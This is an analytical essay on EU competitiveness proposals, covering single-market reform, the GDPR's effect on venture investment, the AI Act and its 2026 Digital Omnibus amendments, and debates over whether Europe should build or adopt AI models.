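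Changes over time are more informative, because tastes change slowly. Garicano cites IMF findings that since the mid-1990s the cost of trading goods has fallen by 11 percent within the EU, but by 16 percent for imports from outside. Bruegel adds that the cost of trading services within the EU has dropped substantially since the mid-2000s. The single market has therefore improved. Garicano also notes that EU countries trade about as much in services with non-EU countries as with each other. A preference for local services cannot easily explain this, since it would reduce both kinds of trade.

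The IMF paper only partly supports the idea that fragmentation holds back start-ups. Adilbish and colleagues find that small markets and weak market-based finance limit Europe's leading companies, while young companies suffer mainly from shortages of skills and risk capital. Fragmentation may still contribute to the shortage of capital. The IMF's *Making European Reforms a Success on the Ground* (2025) reports that over 60 percent of venture investors in European start-ups come from the start-up's own country, while only 30 percent of investors in American start-ups come from the same state.

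### The GDPR and venture investment

Garicano and colleagues use the GDPR as their main example of a fixed cost that favours large American companies. They cite a 2021 paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, which found that the law reduced technology venture investment in the EU by 26 percent relative to the United States. This figure is relative, so European investment itself may not have fallen by 26 percent. Because the paper uses American investment to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law, anything else that helped American start-ups more than European ones after the law took effect could distort the result.

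The period is also short. Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, points out in *About ‘The Constitution of Innovation’* (2025) that the data run from 2014 to April 2019, ending eleven months after the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. He says that a follow-up paper of June 2025, which the three economists wrote with Mario Leccese, covers the same period. Data from so short a period cannot show whether investors held back for a year while they learned what the law required or start-ups suffered lasting harm.

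The 26 percent figure also doesn't show that fixed costs caused the fall in venture investment. Investment would also fall if the GDPR made businesses that depend on personal data less profitable, whatever their size. A direct test would compare how large and small companies fared under the law. Silicon Continent also cites Draghi's claim that the GDPR raised the cost of data for European companies by 20 percent relative to American ones, but Mantelero considers Draghi's evidence on this subject equally poor.

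### The six reforms

The manifesto goes beyond the Draghi report mainly by limiting what the EU may do. Draghi proposes a broad programme with common funding, while Garicano and his colleagues would confine the EU to the single market and a few other core tasks but give EU law more force in those areas.

Garicano and colleagues would begin by replacing directives with regulations. National parliaments often add their own requirements when they write a directive into law, a practice called gold-plating. Under a regulation, a company could read one text and rely on it in any national court. ELIAMEP (2026), a Greek think tank, describes the choice between uniform regulations and "tailored" directives as a core debate about the single market. Enrico Letta's 2024 report gave regulations priority, while the manifesto wants a moratorium on directives. But the GDPR is a regulation, and it still left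 companies with a separate authority in each country. Garicano and colleagues partly recognise the problem when they warn against "fake regulations" that leave room for national additions.

Their second reform would create specialised commercial courts. A French company shut out by Italian rules could sue Italy in English and get a decision within 180 days. The court could award lost profits and issue an EU-wide injunction. If it struck down one country's licence requirement, similar requirements in other countries would fall too. For a small company, this would be the most valuable of the six reforms, because today it must complain to the Commission or sue in a national court whose judges may know little EU law.

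The third is automatic field pre-emption. Once the EU had regulated a subject within its exclusive powers or the single market, all national and local rules on that subject would cease to apply. A bank would no longer have to meet national requirements on top of European ones. This is the most direct solution to overlapping rules, but it would remove good national rules along with bad ones, and governments could not strengthen a weak European rule.

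The fourth reform is a 28th regime, an optional European company law, versions of which Draghi and Letta also proposed. The EU has had a similar option since 2004, when firms became able to register as a European Company, or Societas Europaea, but only 3,000 to 5,000 of the EU's 23 million companies have done so. Most are large. Founders must first negotiate with employee representatives from every country involved. The company must then follow the EU regulation, the national law that implements it, ordinary national company law and its own statutes, and an optional regime fails when it adds a layer of law instead of removing one.

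Garicano and colleagues want the new regime to govern a company's internal affairs, such as shareholder rights, without reference to national law. Companies could complete every step online, from formation to dissolution, and take disputes to the new commercial courts. In November 2025, before the Commission had published its proposal, they expected its version to fail because a leaked plan for 2026 described it as a directive, which would produce a different "28th regime" in each country.

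They also cite an American reform that let companies bypass state securities laws, after which late-stage companies became four times more likely to attract investors from other states. The precedent is encouraging but inexact, because the reform changed the rules for raising money while companies continued to incorporate under state law. The manifesto's regime would also leave each country's mandatory public policy laws in force, so a company that chose it could still face different rules in each country where it operated.

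The fifth reform is to use existing institutions instead of building new ones. The manifesto suggests that the Unified Patent Court, which several EU countries share, could also hear trademark and copyright disputes. A company could then bring several kinds of intellectual property case to one court. The benefit would not extend to countries that have not joined, such as Spain.

Finally, EU laws would expire after a set period unless evidence showed they were still needed. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would also have to publish a short cost-benefit analysis of any major amendment before agreeing on a final text. At present only the Commission's first draft needs such an analysis. Meyers, de Streel and Manganelli (2026), in *Charting a European path to competitiveness*, likewise want lawmakers to update impact assessments throughout the process. Apple,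 Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of their project, but the proposal is hard to fault. Expiry dates are riskier, because a law that opened a market could lapse along with the bad ones, and companies would lose some of the "unwavering legal certainty" that the manifesto promises them.

### Whether the plan needs a new treaty

Garicano and colleagues say that none of this requires a new treaty. That seems right for cost-benefit analysis and sunset clauses. But the moratorium on directives could not be complete because, as they note, the treaties require directives in some areas.

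The courts are harder to fit into the current treaties. EU lawmakers can attach specialised courts to the General Court, as the manifesto says. But under the treaties, only the Commission and other member states can sue a member state directly before an EU court, and private companies must go to national courts. A company's right to sue a government before an EU court would be new, and lawmakers probably could not create it simply by setting up a specialised court.

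Making pre-emption automatic would probably require changing Protocol 25 to the EU treaties, which has the same rank as the treaties. The EU shares power over the single market with its member states. Under the protocol, when the EU uses a shared power, its action covers only the points governed by the act concerned, not the whole area. Lawmakers can still write broad pre-emption into a particular law.

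The 28th regime needs no treaty change but may need the consent of every government. In 2006 the Court of Justice upheld the use of unanimity to create the European Cooperative Society, because a new legal form that leaves national forms unchanged does not harmonise them. If the same reasoning applies, a single government could block the kind of regime proposed in the manifesto, whereas a directive harmonising national company laws could pass by majority.

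### Rights and democracy

Mantelero calls the manifesto "largely anecdotal" and says it offers no evidence that the EU's many goals caused the market's fragmentation. The examples of blocked goods are anecdotal, but the enforcement figures are not. Mantelero is right that the causal evidence is missing. Garicano suggests that the Commission goes easy on governments to win support for other plans, which is plausible, but he infers it from two trends that happened together.

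Mantelero also objects to making growth the EU's overriding aim. He argues that the EU must balance economic interests against the rights in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, since other countries have grown without becoming freer or more democratic. Garicano and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that only a prosperous Europe can pay for its welfare states and that member states can regulate matters outside the market themselves. National regulation works better for the length of the working week than for personal data, which cross borders easily. A country with strict privacy rules could do little to protect its citizens' privacy if it had to admit services from countries with lax rules.

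Mutual recognition also affects who makes the rules. If every product that is legal in Lisbon must be legal in Berlin, German consumers live partly under rules made by a parliament they did not elect. They do have some say over common European rules through their government and their members of the European Parliament. Meyers and colleagues point out that the single market rests on regulation, and they consider a simple choice between regulation and innovation artificial.

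## The AI Act and the case for adopting AI rather than racing to build it

Draghi wanted Europe both to build AI and to use it more widely. His 2024 report recommended more public computing power for training models, AI plans for chosen industries, and simpler rules under the GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. According to the report's figures, quoted in *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni 2025), only 11 percent of EU companies used AI, against a target of 75 percent by 2030. The EU attracted 8 billion dollars of AI venture capital in 2023, compared with 68 billion in the United States.

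A year later he was more specific about the AI Act. Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, said that the Act's bans on the most dangerous uses had taken effect without major complications. But he called for a pause in the rules for high-risk systems, which are used in areas such as education or hiring and face the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban. He wanted to understand the drawbacks first, and thought regulators should generally judge models by the risks they turn out to pose in use.

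Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo had made a similar request two months earlier, but they wanted to delete high-risk provisions rather than pause them. They also share Draghi's interest in industry. Draghi said that European companies hold more than half of the world market for industrial automation, yet only about 10 percent of manufacturers had used AI the year before. But Draghi welcomed plans for at least five "gigafactories", data centres with over 100,000 advanced chips each, while Garicano and Saa-Requejo think Europe can do without model developers and data centres if its companies are free to use AI.

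### An AI tutor under the AI Act

Silicon Continent's main example is an AI tutor that skips what a child already knows and spends more time on what the child finds hard. In Palo Alto, an American entrepreneur building one told the blog that he would stay out of Europe because the tutor would soon be illegal there.

Silicon Continent's *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act* lists what a start-up must do before it releases such a tutor. It must manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, log the system's activity and build in human oversight with a stop button. It must also protect the system from attack, monitor it after release and keep its records for ten years. According to the post, the start-up then needs a certificate from a designated authority and must submit a fundamental rights impact assessment to a regulator. Mistakes could bring a fine of 15 million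 euros or 3 percent of revenue, whichever is higher.

Several of these claims are wrong. Under the law's text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, companies assess most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for education, without an outside assessor. The rights assessment isn't normally the start-up's job either. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, certain users of a system must do it, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, which here means the school. A start-up that ran its own school might have to do one too. For small companies, Article 99(6) of the Act caps fines at the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with revenue of 1 million euros risks a fine of up to 30,000 euros, not 15 million.

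The tutor may not be high-risk. On the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, for example, a learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide pupils' grades, but a companion that adapts the material and pace for pupils with dyslexia or ADHD is not, provided nobody uses it for grading. The Act itself refers more broadly to systems that evaluate learning outcomes. According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, so an entrepreneur deciding in 2025 had good reason to be unsure.

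The Act bans AI that infers pupils' emotions, so it would be illegal for the tutor to monitor a child's face for signs of frustration. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) refers to biometric data, such as facial images, so a tutor that slowed down after several wrong answers would probably be allowed.

The post also says that two humans must supervise an AI bank teller that uses real-time biometric information. The European Commission's *Article 14* page limits the two-person check to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement. A teller that only confirms that customers are who they say they are is exempt. The Commission's *Biometrics* page explicitly excludes logging in to a bank account and calling a bank's customer service. Even where the rule applies, the two people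 confirm an identification before the bank acts on it, without having to supervise the teller continuously. One of them may be the system's operator.

Under the corrected list, a young company that assesses itself avoids the assessor's fee and the wait, but it must still produce the documentation, the logs and the quality system, which is a lot of work. The blog's point about fixed costs therefore holds, although its examples exaggerate them.

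### Rules before or after harm

Silicon Continent cites a September 2025 *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* interview with Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, to explain part of the law's complexity. The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, national governments were a week from settling their position on the law. Mazzini recalls enormous time pressure and "apocalyptic scenarios". Because the Parliament's and the Commission's terms would end in 2024, lawmakers added a section on general-purpose models to the nearly finished text instead of starting a separate process. Mazzini now wants to stop the law or change it substantially, and says it would have been better to close specific legal gaps.

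The blog acknowledges that the rush doesn't explain the rules that affect the tutor, because the high-risk categories, including education, were in the plan before ChatGPT. The rush does explain the rules for the makers of large models, few of whom are European.

The argument for acting before harm occurs is strongest in these older categories. If a biased system places a pupil in the wrong class, the pupil may never find out why and cannot easily get the lost years back. Csernatoni adds that oversight builds the trust companies need before they adopt AI, and that the Act imposes no heavy duties on most systems. She blames Europe's weakness mainly on scarce funding, fragmented markets and dependence on foreign cloud providers.

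Garicano and Saa-Requejo want regulators to review AI after release and keep a rule only where someone has demonstrated harm. Existing law can deal with some harms after release. DLA Piper's *Diritto intelligente* (2026) describes a Munich court ruling that treated Google's AI-generated search answers as Google's own statements, which removed its usual protection as an intermediary. But Garicano and Saa-Requejo also suggest dropping the EU's extension of strict product liability to AI, under which injured people need not prove that the maker was careless. Victims would depend more on liability if AI were released without prior approval, so weakening both at once is hard to defend.

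The blog's posts on the AI Act and the two essays with Saa-Requejo don't discuss how to prevent AI from escaping human control or helping people build weapons. The posts mention extinction warnings only as a cause of hasty lawmaking, and the first essay says that EU regulation should shift "from safety to value capture". Correcting mistakes after release is reasonable for AI tutors and bank tellers, but it doesn't protect against an irreversible disaster.

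### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved the amendment in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

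The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty, so the law is much harder to follow without standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

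Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She is largely right about the tutor, whose maker will face nearly the same duties sixteen months later. Manufacturers gained more. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves a machine's performance or convenience no longer counts as one just because it is part of a regulated product. It also moves machinery out of the full high-risk regime. But according to the guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, so manufacturers will avoid two overlapping laws but still have to meet substantially the same requirements.

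The Omnibus included the delay Draghi wanted, but with a fixed end date and no general move to judging AI after release. It also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and apps that create fake nude images of real people.

### The smart second mover

In *The smart second mover* (July 2025), Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the race to build frontier models may not be worth winning. The price of using a model of given ability has collapsed, and several companies sell similar ones. If models become interchangeable, competition will push down their makers' profits, and the value will go to whoever applies the models best. Europe could then do well from technology pioneered elsewhere, as Germany and America did with British technology in the nineteenth century. Europe has carmakers, drug companies and machine builders that could use AI, and a large if imperfect single market. The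 danger is that these companies end up like Europe's telephone operators, which carry data for American technology firms that earn most of the money.

The first of the essay's five proposals is deregulation, but its legal references are unreliable. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want to remove Article 6 and Annex III of the AI Act, which they say govern manufacturing and health care. But Annex III mainly covers uses such as hiring, education and policing, while machinery and medical devices come under Annex I. The essay also cites Article 52 for the transparency, logging and assessment duties, which are in Articles 50, 12 and 43 of the final law.

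The open standards proposed in the essay would require every model sold in Europe to offer a standard interface, so that a company could change supplier without rebuilding its software. Companies could also take their training data with them, and suppliers could not demand exclusivity. The precedent is an EU payments law that made banks open their systems to other firms and, according to the essay, created a competitive market in financial technology.

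Garicano and Saa-Requejo also propose pooling data by industry. Factories across Europe would contribute anonymised production data, as in Germany's Manufacturing-X project, and health systems would contribute patient records and genetic data for drug research. This proposal is in tension with their advice that companies develop proprietary data to avoid becoming interchangeable, because the manufacturers with the best data would have the least reason to share it.

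The tax measures include large deductions for building AI into production and faster write-offs for equipment. The essay cites Ireland's 25 percent research tax credit, but Ireland also had a low corporate tax rate, so the credit's effect is hard to isolate. In education, the EU would compare national experiments with AI through randomised trials. Garicano usually treats Europe's fragmentation as a weakness, but here he counts it as an advantage because 27 school systems can test more ideas than one.

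To counter the fear of dependence, the essay argues that Spotify and SAP became global companies even though Apple and Google control the phone platforms. SAP is a poor example because it was selling business software decades before the smartphone. Spotify is a better one, but it spent years fighting Apple's app store rules, and that fight supports the case for keeping platforms open.

### Drones, cars and a digital tax

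Silicon Continent's *The Smart Second Mover, Part II* (2026), by the same two authors, calls the first prescription incomplete. They had assumed that once the EU removed bad rules, companies would emerge that turn general models into products for hospitals, schools and factories. They now think this implementation layer needs a push from public buyers.

Their model is Ukraine, which had seven drone manufacturers before Russia's full-scale invasion and more than 500 by 2025, producing four million drones a year. The defence ministry committed over 2.5 billion dollars to domestic manufacturers in 2024 and 2025, and military units could choose and order drones themselves. A state programme also gave small teams over 540 grants worth a total of 50 million dollars. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want the EU to set common specifications for AI tools in defence, health, education, and tax and social security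 administration, while letting individual hospitals, schools and offices decide what to buy.

They admit that war removes bureaucratic resistance and gives buyers an unusually strong reason to choose well. Soldiers soon learn whether a drone works, while a hospital may need years to learn whether a diagnostic tool improves treatment. The essay also overstates Europe's buying power by citing public spending of up to half of GDP. Much of that spending goes to pensions and salaries, and Draghi puts public procurement at 16 percent of GDP.

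The other proposal is a tax on large digital companies, which could pay part of it by funding joint ventures with European partners. An American AI company might, for example, set up a business with European engineers to build software that helps doctors make decisions. The company would have a reason to share what it knows, because its stake would be worth more if the venture succeeded. Companies could also pay in cash, which would fund public purchases of AI. The tax would be hard to pass because EU tax measures need the consent of every member state.

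The evidence for joint ventures comes from Chinese car making. From 1994 foreign carmakers could manufacture in China only with a Chinese partner, and could own at most half of the business. The policy failed in its main aim, because the state-owned partners were content with the profits from Volkswagen and General Motors models and did not learn to design competitive cars. He Guangyuan, industry minister in 1994, later compared the policy to opium. Yet Chinese cars improved. Domestic models had 65 percent more faults than joint-venture models in 2001, but only 33 percent more by 2014. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Jie Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that knowledge spread through workers who changed jobs and through suppliers who sold the same parts to everyone.

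This is stronger evidence for the value of foreign factories than for forced partnerships. The workers moved mainly to Chinese firms affiliated with the joint ventures, but the eventual winners in electric cars, such as BYD and Geely, were independent. These firms benefited through the suppliers, and foreign carmakers would have needed local suppliers even if they had fully owned their Chinese factories. The gains also took decades, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

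Garicano and Saa-Requejo call their plan industrial policy. They defend it on the grounds that governments have to make these purchases anyway, the objective is clear, and Europe has few established AI implementers who could capture the subsidies. They also admit that the joint ventures might end up collecting fees, as the Chinese carmakers did. Their defence is fair for public purchasing, but it doesn't cover the mandated interfaces. Garicano criticises the EU for regulating harms before they occur, and lock-in to a single AI supplier largely hasn't occurred yet. His own evidence for cheap, interchangeable models is that the leading model keeps changing, which suggests that customers can still switch.

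The second essay says a hospital should be able to replace the model inside a tool in a day, as easily as a light bulb. A standard interface would make the new model easy to connect, but it might make different mistakes, so the hospital would have to retest the tool. If the tool is high-risk, the AI Act also requires a new assessment when a change affects compliance and was not planned for in the original assessment.

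Easy switching is another difficulty for the strategy. The first essay tells European companies to build "switching costs through deep integration" so that customers stay. The second says that hospitals must be able to replace the whole tool without losing data or retraining staff. If every tool is that easy to replace, competition will reduce its maker's profits just as it reduces the model companies'. Hospitals and patients would gain, which may be the better outcome for Europe, but easy switching would not produce the highly profitable AI companies that the first essay's strategy is meant to create.

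### Will models become interchangeable?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo call this a conjecture. They concede in a footnote to the second essay that "all of this changes" if a single firm achieves artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and the industry becomes concentrated. They add that no other prediction could be relied on then either. But the strategy would also suffer if a few companies kept a lasting lead without any of them achieving artificial general intelligence.

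Prices only partly support the conjecture. A given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, but customers still pay much more for the best model available. In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* (2026), Pieter Garicano and his colleague Simon Grimm argue that small differences in performance can decide a lawsuit or a financial trade. They report that the French AI company Mistral had less than 1 percent of the revenue of Anthropic, the American maker of Claude. They write, on the blog where Luis had made the opposite case, that "in a world of highly skewed returns to capabilities, the second mover earns nothing." They mean a second mover in building models, but their argument also weakens the claim that models are becoming a commodity.

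Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remain some months behind the best public ones. That lag hardly matters for summarising patient notes. But the real gap would be larger if the leading companies kept their best models for internal use. Interface rules would not help European companies use models that are not for sale. If the labs used those models to develop drugs or software themselves, they would compete with the European firms that are supposed to capture the value.

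Relying on American models also carries a political risk. In June 2026 foreign citizens lost access to Anthropic's Fable model, apparently because the Trump administration found export controls the easiest way to shut it down for everyone. Pieter and Grimm reply that such restrictions are less likely if Europe becomes a major customer, because American companies would lobby against losing European sales. They also report that American companies hesitate to build their biggest data centres in Europe partly because they fear "extractive taxes" once they have invested, which is an argument against Luis's digital tax.

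### The case for a European frontier model

Giorgio Presidente, an economist at Bocconi University, considers dependence on a few American owners of AI a security problem. In *The Technological Paradigm, Stupid* (2025), he accepts that European companies can profit from applying AI, but warns that this would deepen their reliance on the people who control the best models. He sees merit in a publicly controlled European venture, like the physics laboratory CERN, that could pool enough money to compete. But he has little hope that Europe can catch up using current methods, which need vast amounts of data that American companies already hold. He thinks its best chance is to fund risky research into AI that needs less data and energy.

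Pieter and Grimm doubt that a public effort could succeed where richer companies have failed. Meta planned to spend 125 billion dollars on chips in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and was still failing to catch up. In 2005 France and Germany tried to build Quaero, a rival to Google. They soon fell out, and both Quaero and its German offshoot had ended by 2013. These examples are a strong argument against copying the leaders, but a weaker one against the research into different methods that Presidente prefers, which would cost far less and so lose little if it failed.

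Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) agrees with Luis that adoption matters more than development, because rivals can copy a frontier model's abilities and any lead is likely to be temporary. But Bruegel wants stricter enforcement of EU digital law and opposes rules that favour European suppliers in public purchasing. It would limit public investment in computing to what Europe needs to keep its economy running if foreign supply were disrupted. That would provide some insurance against another shutdown like Fable's and cost far less than a frontier programme, although the backup models would be weaker than the ones they replaced.
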